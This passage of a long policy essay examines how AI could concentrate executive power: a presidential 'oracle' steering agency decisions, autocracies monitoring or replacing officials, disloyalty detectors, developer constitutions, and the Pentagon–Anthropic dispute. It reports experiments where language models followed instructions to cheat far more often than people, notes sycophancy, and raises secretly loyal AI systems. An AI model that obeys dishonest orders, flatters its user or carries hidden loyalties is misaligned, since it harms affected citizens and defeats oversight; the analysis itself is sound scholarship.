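The remaining mechanism for that control is a model that developers would train on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Agencies would then run memos, agendas and draft decisions through it. In their December 2025 conversation, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Rozenshtein call such a system an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before putting a policy into effect. White House staff would regularly show the president a few of its answers and use his corrections to update it.

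Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 issues closely. The model could produce answers on all the others. It could compare a wetlands permit with the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic food labels with his farm policy, even if he had never thought about either. Because agencies manage their email centrally and employees have little legal privacy at work, software could also search staff messages for signs of dissent. A company that controls access to its model may object to a use, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Meta cannot withdraw an open model that an agency has already downloaded.

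Jack Goldsmith, also a law professor, doubted that a model could predict a president so well. He cited a second strike by American forces on a boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thought that Trump would have approved the strike as long as it caused no bad publicity, but admitted that Trump's preferences are unstable. He replied that the model only has to follow the president's wishes better than the people who now make the decisions, and that it would help most with obscure matters that no political appointee is watching. He would settle for the claim that AI might make the executive 10 percent more powerful, which he thinks lawyers should still regard as a very large change.

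The president's feedback may fail to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose the model handles a million decisions a month and misjudges what the president wants in 1 percent of them, or 10,000. If he personally checks 20 decisions chosen at random, there is an 82 percent chance that he sees none of the mistakes (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If aides choose the 20, they can also decide which mistakes he sees. Officials across the government would then be following the president's wishes as interpreted by a few people who train and test the model, and nothing in *Slaughter* ensures that those people represent him accurately.

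### One benefits appeal

Rozenshtein guesses that 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as claims for benefits or asylum. For example, a warehouse worker with an injured back might apply for Social Security disability payments. If the examiner who reads her medical records turns her down, she can ask for a different examiner to reconsider. If she is refused again, she can get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who questions her, may call a medical expert, and writes a decision with reasons. If she loses, she can ask an appeals council to review the decision and then sue in federal court.

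A president who wanted fewer people to receive payments could ask Congress to change the law or have the agency change its rules, both of which happen in public. He could also privately pressure examiners and judges, but many people would have to receive the message, and any of them could ignore it or show it to a reporter.

If the agency adds a central model trained on the president's preferences, the mildest use would be to have it read the file and draft a decision for the judge. She could rewrite the draft, but she would start from the model's account of the evidence, and with a long queue of cases she may sign drafts she would not have written.

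The model might instead review what judges write. Suppose judges would grant 500 of 1,000 appeals. The model flags 100 of those grants because the president would oppose them, and a judge must write a further justification to keep each one. If judges change half of the flagged grants to refusals, 50 people lose their payments. The model never flags a refusal, so nobody gains payments. No rule has changed, and a judge still signs every decision. If one in ten of those 50 people sues, five cases reach court, and each looks like an ordinary disagreement about medical evidence.

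In the most extreme version, the model's output can override the judge's decision. The worker still gets a hearing, but the judge can no longer grant her claim.

| Check | People decide | Model drafts | Model reviews grants | Model can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second examiner | Reads the file afresh | Reads the file afresh | Reads the file afresh | Can only recommend |
| Judge at the hearing | Can grant the claim | Can grant it by rewriting the draft | Can grant it after extra work | Can only recommend |
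| Disclosure of political pressure | Many people could disclose it | Few people know the model's instructions | Few people know the model's instructions | Few people know the model's instructions |
| Federal court | Open to those who sue | Open to those who sue | Open to those who sue | Open to those who sue |

The court is the only check that remains throughout, and it works for people with the time and help to bring a case. The law would favor the worker, because her claim depends on the statute and her medical evidence, and a president's right to fire an official does not include a right to change who qualifies. But she would have to prove that the president's preferences had affected her case, and she might never learn that the model had flagged it.

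Removing judges could have a similar effect without any AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may have implications for administrative law judges, and a judge who fears dismissal may already know which grants are unwelcome without a model. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build an oracle for everything within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed, but said that a model to score every asylum application "would not be rocket science". Officials could set such a model to reject every applicant under one president and admit every applicant under the next.

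### A model for the president alone

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a response in Lawfare, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that AI would change the presidency more by sending information up to the president than by sending his opinions down. The president would have his own model, and separate AI agents would feed it information from classified and public data. Each agent might cover one cabinet department or one task, such as briefing, legal analysis or finding flaws in plans. DiNapoli prefers several agents to a single system because, if the briefing agent invented a fact about an adversary, the others might never see it, and because auditors could tell which agent had done what.

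He imagines John F. Kennedy consulting such a model during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after hearing from his advisers. The CIA had badly underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba and did not know that some nuclear missiles had already arrived. A model might have made better use of the available reports, but it could not have analysed information that nobody had collected.

DiNapoli finds few legal limits on the president's use of the model. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. The Fourth Amendment would still bar him from using the model for unlawful surveillance, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of his questions and the model's answers. Congress could refuse to pay for a model that did not keep these records. Some decisions belong to the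 president personally. The Justice Department's legal advisers have concluded that he cannot delegate the choice to sign or veto a bill, but it is less clear whether he breaks the law by always doing what a model recommends.

DiNapoli's case that such a model is "inevitable" rests largely on evidence from business executives. In research by the software company SAP, 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI insights. SAP sells software to businesses, and saying that one would defer to a machine is different from doing so in a war. DiNapoli acknowledges the danger of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, which at this level could create an echo chamber. Kennedy's advisers could disagree with him in front of one another, and any of them could resign. An AI agent assigned to criticise plans could raise objections, but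 the president could ignore it or switch it off without anyone outside the room knowing.

The president would use DiNapoli's model to learn what his agencies know, and the agencies would use Rozenshtein's to learn what he wants. Career officials now do much of both jobs, and they can also say that a plan is illegal or will not work.

### Whether voters would gain

Goldsmith asked why any of this would be bad. Voters choose the president but not the civil service, and presidents since Jefferson have tried to make officials follow their policies. If the AI obeyed the law, he said, the result would be "the unitary executive on steroids" rather than a dictatorship. Voters who wanted stricter pollution permits could elect a president who promised them and expect every office to comply. Rozenshtein had made a similar point in his lecture, saying somewhat mockingly that if only the president speaks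 for the whole nation, as Roberts has written, then a machine that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions ought to be the height of democratic accountability.

Rozenshtein replied that the argument relies heavily on the condition "constrained by law", but nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably follow the law, and Congress might not require it. He also questioned how much an election settles, since on another view of democracy, a balance between the president, Congress and a permanent civil service better reflects the public's wishes. Policy would also swing much further whenever the presidency changed parties. He suggested that supporters of a strong presidency should imagine the same system under the president they would least like to see.

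Voters also need to know about a decision to hold a president accountable for it. They know about a war or a tax rise, but they are unlikely to know that a model tightened disability decisions by five percentage points. If a newspaper found out, the president could truthfully say that he had never considered the question. An oracle gives him influence over far more decisions than he could defend in a campaign. More control also does not necessarily produce better results. Bednar writes that the evidence suggests presidents' success in achieving their aims depends more on capacity, meaning staff who are able to do the work, than on control.

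### What the government has actually done

Rozenshtein's main example of an agency already using AI to control staff comes from Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In January 2025, federal employees received an email offering deferred resignation, and according to the lecture, DOGE used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to classify the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE reportedly used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Six weeks after the lecture, Rozenshtein was more cautious, telling Goldsmith that he knew of this only from press reports, that DOGE had been "a sort of shambles", and that he did not know how far it had got. The episode shows that someone tried to use AI to sort employees, but it does not establish that a model decided who lost a job.

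Other tools that Rozenshtein and DiNapoli mention are in more regular use, but few of them make decisions about people.

| Tool | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cybersecurity systems | Block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year | Decide |
| FBI tip-line algorithms | Rate thousands of calls a day for threat and credibility | Advise, as described |
| Project Maven | Analyses military video, so that 20 people do work that once took 2,000 | Advises |
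| GenAI.mil | Gives military staff AI for everyday work | Advises |
| DOGE's email classifier | Sorted employees' replies | Unclear |
| Presidential oracle or personal model | Would apply the president's views or brief him | Proposed by scholars |

Project Maven is closest to what Rozenshtein fears, because 1,980 fewer people see the video and could object to its use. But analysing footage is different from ordering a strike. Rozenshtein also cites a ninefold rise in federal uses of generative AI in one year. Agencies list such uses in public inventories, but counting the entries gives the same weight to a tool that summarises meetings as to one that recommends refusing a claim. To learn whether AI has displaced a human check, an outsider would need to know how often staff overrule each tool and what happens to the staff who do.

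There is stronger evidence that the administration has weakened human checks by ordinary means. The diplomatic workforce has shrunk by about 25 percent under Trump, according to a union-led survey that Government Executive reported in December 2026. In a survey that Bednar cites, only 22.5 percent of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. In a 2024 survey, 72 percent said they could do so without fear of reprisal. The surveys may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is very large. Officials who are afraid to report an illegal order are a weaker check, even if AI never replaces them.

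Courts have not always been able to undo the cuts. Judge William Alsup found that the administration had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary employees, but he did not order agencies to rehire them. By the time he ruled, many had found other work, and some of their jobs no longer existed.

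## Automated administration in autocracies

Judges seldom stop an autocrat from dismissing officials, but he still needs people to carry out his orders. He has more reason than an elected president to fear them, because they can overthrow him. AI appeals to autocrats because it might do the work of able subordinates without competing for power. China has used AI to watch its officials, and politicians in Russia and the United Arab Emirates have talked of automating half of government work.

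### Why dictators appoint mediocrities

The idea of a loyalty–competence trade-off comes from research on autocracies. The general best able to win a war is also best able to stage a coup, so a ruler who fears a coup may prefer a less competent general.

Suppose a ruler is choosing a head of security and there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will plot against him. An able chief would fail to stop one plot in ten and a mediocre one four in ten, so the risk from outsiders is 2 percent under the able chief and 8 percent under the mediocre one. But the able chief has a 10 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler, against 1 percent for the mediocre one. The total risk is about 12 percent with the able chief and 9 percent with the mediocre one, so the ruler picks the mediocre one and gets worse protection against outsiders.

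Seva Gunitsky's post on Hegemon quotes Hannah Arendt, who described the people autocratic regimes appoint as "crackpots and fools" whose mediocrity guaranteed their loyalty. Glassel and Scharpf's research on Argentina found a similar pattern lower in the hierarchy. Officers with failing careers had the most to gain from doing a regime's violent work, because it could rescue those careers, according to The New York Times' *Actually, Democracy Dies in H.R.* Few other countries have records good enough to test this, although the two researchers found that Nazi officials similarly used career pressure to recruit commanders for mobile killing squads.

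In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers autocrats two ways out of the trade-off. A ruler could use AI to monitor his subordinates or to replace them. In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky calls these "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". If monitoring cut the able security chief's chance of a successful coup from 10 percent to 3, the total risk under him would fall to about 5 percent, low enough for the ruler to appoint him. Replacing the chief with a machine would remove the risk that he poses.

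A ruler might also keep a loyal but mediocre official and give him an AI that does the difficult parts of his job. That would require much less trust in machines than replacing him, and less change to the government.

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies built a system to monitor officials, which its researchers called Zero Trust. It could search more than 150 protected government databases, according to Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), a report in the South China Morning Post. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the system estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when that chance passed a set level. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had received the road the government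 had paid for.

From 2012 to early 2019, the Zero Trust system caught 8,721 government employees in embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Over roughly the same period, the authorities disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees, so the system can account for at most about 0.6 percent of them.

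The researchers had confined the system to 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, to avoid provoking bureaucrats, but they still met resistance. A discipline official in Jiangxi province said that nobody handed over data willingly, and some officials pointed out that no law authorised a machine to access sensitive databases. Gunitsky dates the rollback to 2019, but at least three local governments had already switched the system off by early February of that year. He thinks the system probably worked too well for local officials to tolerate. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from people who built or used the system, and none of the local authorities answered Chen's questions.

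Zero Trust searched for corruption, not disloyalty, but the two can be hard to separate in China. Stefanie Kam notes in RSIS' *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) that several of the recently purged ministers faced accusations of both. A system that finds something punishable in most officials' files would let a ruler choose whom to punish.

China has since expanded this kind of monitoring. Kam describes how inspectors in Heilongjiang province used the language model DeepSeek in March 2025 to find old-age subsidies still going to three dead people. In early 2026, eight national agencies issued guidelines on using AI to detect rigged tenders. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that investigators detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets in Zhejiang province, after AI flagged several projects. A court sentenced him to two and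 a half years. The account comes from state television, which has little reason to report false alarms. Local officials may find a tool that checks tenders easier to accept than one that checks their relatives' bank accounts.

### Half the government by 2028

Some autocracies have gone further and discussed replacing officials with AI. According to Gunitsky, the Russian minister for digital development estimated in 2025 that AI could take over the jobs of half of all state officials, or perhaps slightly more. The head of the state broadcaster RT has said that some of its news presenters are not real people and that the police won't search their homes. Such presenters also can't protest on air, as a Russian television employee did shortly after the invasion of Ukraine.

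Russian investigators use AI to do more of their existing work, but they still have to build the cases themselves. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Alexander Bastrykin, who heads the Investigative Committee, says the committee's software searches terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects.

The United Arab Emirates has made the most specific promise. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would be working across half of the federal government within two years. He said AI could now run a series of actions "without human intervention" (Mondal, *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*). The government showed early public-service agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials (The Media Line, *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*). In August more than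 100 officials attended a workshop to start the project's strategy and policy part (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026).

The cabinet approved the strategy on 25 November, seven months into the two-year period. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run agents, and reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant the public can use from March 2027. Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, lists targets that include training 80,000 federal employees and halving the time government operations take. It gives no figure for the share of operations agents have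 taken over.

That share will depend heavily on which services count. If AI agents complete 20 of a ministry's 100 services without staff, and draft replies for employees to check in another 40, the ministry could report 20 percent or 60 percent. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target was achievable if it included AI-assisted services, but that a lack of trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A self-assessment will help determine which systems qualify as agentic, according to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations to be powered*, and federal bodies under pressure to reach 50 percent will have a reason to define the term broadly.

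Gunitsky treats the Emirati plan as part of an autocratic project to get rid of unreliable subordinates. The government describes it as a way to cut paperwork, and the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, says that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. Automating routine services such as passport renewal does little to protect a ruler from a coup. The Presidential Court, which is closer to the centre of power, plans to convert 75 percent of its own services, but this is also only a target.

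### The calibration dilemma

A ruler who uses AI to find disloyal officials has to decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. The system will accuse many innocent people if the threshold is low and miss real opponents if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They write about citizens, but the same tradeoff applies to officials.

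In this invented example, 1,000 of a million officials are disloyal. A detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the loyal ones. It therefore flags 950 disloyal officials and 49,950 of the 999,000 loyal ones. Under 2 percent of the 50,900 people flagged are disloyal. The ruler can raise the threshold, as in the other rows.

| Threshold | Disloyal officials caught | Loyal officials flagged | Share of flags that are right | Disloyal officials missed |
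|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 50 |
| Medium | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 200 |
| High | 500 | 999 | 33% | 500 |

At the low threshold, spending two working days checking each person would keep about 450 investigators busy for a year. Punishing everyone without checking would be faster, but if just 3 percent of the wrongly accused turned against the ruler, he would gain about 1,500 disloyal officials while catching 950.

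Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that regimes respond by swinging between strictness and leniency, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's Health Code, which classed people as green, yellow or red during the pandemic and restricted their movement accordingly. People coded red by mistake had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. After demonstrations in several cities that November, Beijing abruptly loosened its controls. Anger at lockdowns in general also drove those demonstrations, so they are imperfect evidence about software thresholds. The Henan episode shows that local officials can use a tool of central control for their own purposes.

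Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will not remove the dilemma because real opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data they send upward. They overstate the problem of rarity. A detector that caught 99 percent of disloyal officials and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of loyal ones would flag 1,989 people, about half of them disloyal, and investigators could check that many. Detectors also do better in small groups already under suspicion. If ten of 100 generals were disloyal, even the original detector would flag about 14 of them, and two-thirds of those flagged would be disloyal.

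The harder problem is training a detector that accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which used data on Chinese censorship. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the worse an AI was at deciding what to censor, because frightened people had stopped writing what they thought. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to speak openly again, and more data did not easily solve the problem. Officials who know that software monitors their email will presumably write loyal emails. A detector trained on past purges would also learn to recognise the kind of people the ruler used to distrust, who may differ from those now planning to remove him.

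False positives also matter less to a ruler who can replace the people he dismisses. Firing all 50,900 flagged people would remove about 5 percent of his workforce, and if AI could do their jobs, he might accept that loss every year. Monitoring and replacement could therefore be more dangerous together than separately.

### Depending on engineers instead

The main objection to automating an autocracy's administration, raised by Gunitsky, is that the ruler would still depend on engineers. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected the emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. The engineers can change which threats the system flags and how it presents them.

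Gunitsky thinks regimes already recognise this. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription instead of threatening them. But Russia's banks and arms factories also needed programmers, so the concessions don't show that Putin feared the ones who ran his surveillance.

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI, so they rent it from abroad. The Emirates, for example, are building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, which will operate it with Oracle. Relying on foreigners can protect a ruler because they are less likely to join a palace plot. Rulers have long hired foreign guards for this reason, and Abu Dhabi paid for a foreign battalion in 2011. But another government can cut off the supply of AI. Gunitsky recounts that in June 2026 a US export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's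 two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the end of the month.

The Emirati government seems aware of this risk. It wants at least 90 percent of its agentic systems to run inside secure government infrastructure, and FedAI will offer open models that no supplier can withdraw once the government has a copy. But government staff still need training, and the nine companies that will provide it include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026).

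More capable AI might end some of this dependence. Engineers have leverage over a ruler partly because his systems would deteriorate if they left. If AI could repair and retrain itself, they would lose that source of leverage. Gunitsky doubts that this is close, although a prominent AI researcher told him it was.

But engineers also decide how a system behaves before they hand it over. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few systems with a secret loyalty. If a ruler then dismissed the engineers as no longer needed, he would lose the people best able to find what one of them had hidden. He could buy an AI from a rival company to inspect the first, so that a plotter would need accomplices at both companies. But if the two systems disagreed, he would have to decide which to believe, and he would be no better at judging them than he was at judging the engineers.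 More capable AI would probably end his daily need for engineers, but not his need to trust whoever built it.

### From seeing to enforcing

A regime that can identify all its opponents still needs people to arrest them. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Suppose cameras identify 10,000 offenders a day and each arrest takes two officers two hours. The regime then needs 5,000 officers working eight-hour shifts just to make arrests, and it would need more if better cameras identified more offenders.

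Iran is the clearest example. The government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to break it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that when millions of people joined the protests of January 2026, the regime survived through "extreme violence", using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Even with the cameras, it still needed men willing to shoot. It may have used foreign militias partly because it doubted its own forces, though there could have been other reasons.

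However, some punishments need very few enforcers. An agency can stop a pension, freeze a bank account or refuse a work permit by changing a record. The depositors in Henan could not travel because somebody had changed the colour of their codes, and the station guards only had to follow the rule they applied to everyone. Lian's objection therefore applies more strongly to mass arrests than to penalties imposed through databases. An automated administration would make database penalties easier to impose, because more of what people need would depend on records it controls.

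### What carries over to democracies

An elected leader may want obedient officials for the same reasons as an autocrat, and can buy similar tools. In a preprint that Tech Policy Press describes, Sania, Ziosi and Barez study authoritarian practices rather than types of country, because the same AI features can make control easier and hide who is responsible for it in any country. A system that finds bribes by comparing bank records and phone calls could also find an official who called a journalist. Maria Nagawa makes this connection in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), warning that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out the officials who protect democracy by delaying, leaking and refusing.

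False alarms could also do harm in a democracy beyond the dismissals themselves. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal officials and they are dismissed, their colleagues will notice, and many may stop writing critical memos without being ordered to. A leader who wanted to discourage internal criticism could therefore use even an inaccurate detector.

The shortage of honest data may protect people less in a democracy than under an established dictatorship, because officials who have been free to disagree leave years of frank emails and meeting notes. A newly elected leader with authoritarian aims could use those records to train an AI to detect dissent before officials learned to hide their views. No study has tested this on officials, but it follows from the finding that censorship reduces what an AI can learn.

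Other parts of the comparison don't apply to democracies. Elected leaders mostly fear losing votes, not coups, so they have less reason to appoint incompetent generals and more reason to care whether pensions arrive on time. Officials whom a detector wrongly accuses can often sue, join a union or talk to the press, which worsens the calibration dilemma for a government that flags too many people. Engineers can also object in public, and a company can refuse a contract without expecting police retaliation. But engineers' power over an autocrat is not in itself a democratic check, because voters cannot remove the engineers, who may use that power to protect the public, raise their own pay or install a different autocrat.

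## Whether AI agents refuse improper orders

A leader who replaces officials with AI avoids refusals only if the AI does what he asks. Developers can train a model to decline some requests, and suppliers can write limits into their contracts. In experiments, however, language models carried out dishonest instructions far more often than people did. When one supplier held to its limits on military use in 2026, the American government blacklisted it.

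### Dice, taxes and obedient machines

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond when someone asks them to cheat. In the main task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so a participant earned 35 cents by reporting honestly and 60 cents by reporting ten sixes.

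In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and a machine agent who would report die rolls for them. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of these people refused, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people and machines, so the wording doesn't explain it.

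The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing, compared with about 95 percent of those to cheat fully on the dice. Across the two tasks, people obeyed between 25 and 40 percent. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models obeyed less often in the tax task because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. If so, a model might refuse an order to rig an election but carry out an order to audit a list of charities, even if both orders were part of the same plan.

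Warnings helped, but their effect depended heavily on where the researchers put them. They tried a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. In the dice task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The three newer models still cheated more than half the time unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message.

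A prohibition in the prompt is an awkward safeguard for government. An agency's lawyers could write one into the system prompt, but the user may be the official who wants something improper done, and he has no reason to end his request with a prohibition. The lawyers would also have to foresee the particular abuse, since the general reminder was less effective.

A leader may be able to get an AI agent to act improperly without ordering it to. In two earlier studies, the researchers varied how people told a simple machine what die rolls to report. Among people who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. That fell to about 75 percent when people had to specify a number for each roll, about 50 percent when they picked example data to train the machine, and about 15 percent when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People who set the dial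 did not have to tell the machine explicitly to lie. Similarly, a minister could tell a benefits system to minimise spending, and it might then turn away people who qualified without anyone having asked it to break the law.

People who could see agents' past reports before choosing one also preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A leader comparing models before buying one could also choose a dishonest one.

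These results don't show that officials would refuse half of all improper orders. The human agents were online volunteers who stood to lose a few cents and would never meet the person instructing them. An army officer who refuses may lose his career, so he may obey more often. A die roll for cents is also weak evidence of how a model would respond to a plan to arrest legislators. The four models are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often, though the researchers noticed that GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to warnings.

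A closer test would give a current model tools and a long task, and vary the official's rank, the wording of the order and how plainly illegal it looks. It would also need to include lawful orders, because a model that refused every order would score perfectly on the unlawful ones but be useless to a government.

### What developers write down

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the model as one of the "many hands" a power grab needs. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. An improper order is harder to recognise in the second case, since an employee may need a lawyer to tell him that a pricing agreement is illegal.

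OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which places the company's own rules above the instructions of the businesses and people who use its models. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that nobody should use the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. These rules mostly ban specific uses, whereas Anthropic also asks Claude to judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately. A list of banned uses is easier to check, but a leader could still take power in a way its writers had not foreseen.

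A developer can turn such a document into training material. Suppose a minister asks for the home addresses of journalists who criticised him. The model being trained writes several answers, another model ranks them by how well they follow the document, and training makes answers like the highest-ranked ones more likely. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution "plays a crucial role in our training process". The trained model acts on tendencies that usually match the document, rather than looking up the text as a judge looks up a statute, and those tendencies may fail in situations unlike the ones in training.

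An official might ask an agent to match two spreadsheets by name and return the rows that appear in both. If one holds tax records and the other lists people who attended a protest, the result is a list of critics to investigate. A model that has learned to refuse "help me punish protesters" could still do the matching, especially if the second file has an uninformative name. The model that ranks answers during training can make the same mistake, and training would then reinforce it.

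Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its mainline models, and that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Governments often want specialised versions, so a defence ministry may use a model for which the company has promised less, although a refusal there could matter more than in a public chatbot.

Claude's constitution also gives citizens nothing to enforce. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for aligning the model, not a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability. If Claude helped an official compile that list of critics, the people on it could not sue Anthropic for breaching the constitution.

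### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also limit a model's use by contract. The American military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks ran into trouble that September, when the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

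The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Mass surveillance and warfare have always needed many people, any of whom could refuse or talk to a reporter.

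In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded that Anthropic remove the remaining limits too. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, he also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" unrestricted access. Within days Hegseth took nearly the opposite course and declared the company a danger to the military.

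On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside their military work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The military kept using Claude for a while, including to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

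The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no hearing, and had gone beyond what the first law allows. National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael assumed in the memorandum that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, a claim the government later gave up.

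Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not rule that it had to accept Anthropic's terms. The sanctions were unlawful because they went much further than choosing another supplier.

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that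 the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, alongside wider bans | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Suspended the sanctions, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
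| Main ruling | Struck down the sanctions, 27 August | Upheld the designation, 25 September |
| Main reason | Retaliation for public criticism | Reasonable doubt that Claude would do the work |
| Effect | Other agencies may use Claude | The Pentagon may exclude Claude, including from contractors' work for it |

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Lin examined why the government had acted and found that it wanted to punish the supplier. The Washington majority held that a supplier's restrictions can make the supplier a risk whatever its motives, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

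They differ more on what Anthropic might do to a model already in military use. Lin found that the company has no access to models deployed in national security systems, so it could not switch Claude off during an operation. It presumably couldn't see a forbidden use there either. If so, a contractual limit on a classified system would depend on the Pentagon's honesty, someone disclosing a breach, or Claude refusing the task. Of these, only refusal works without a person, and it is also what worried the majority.

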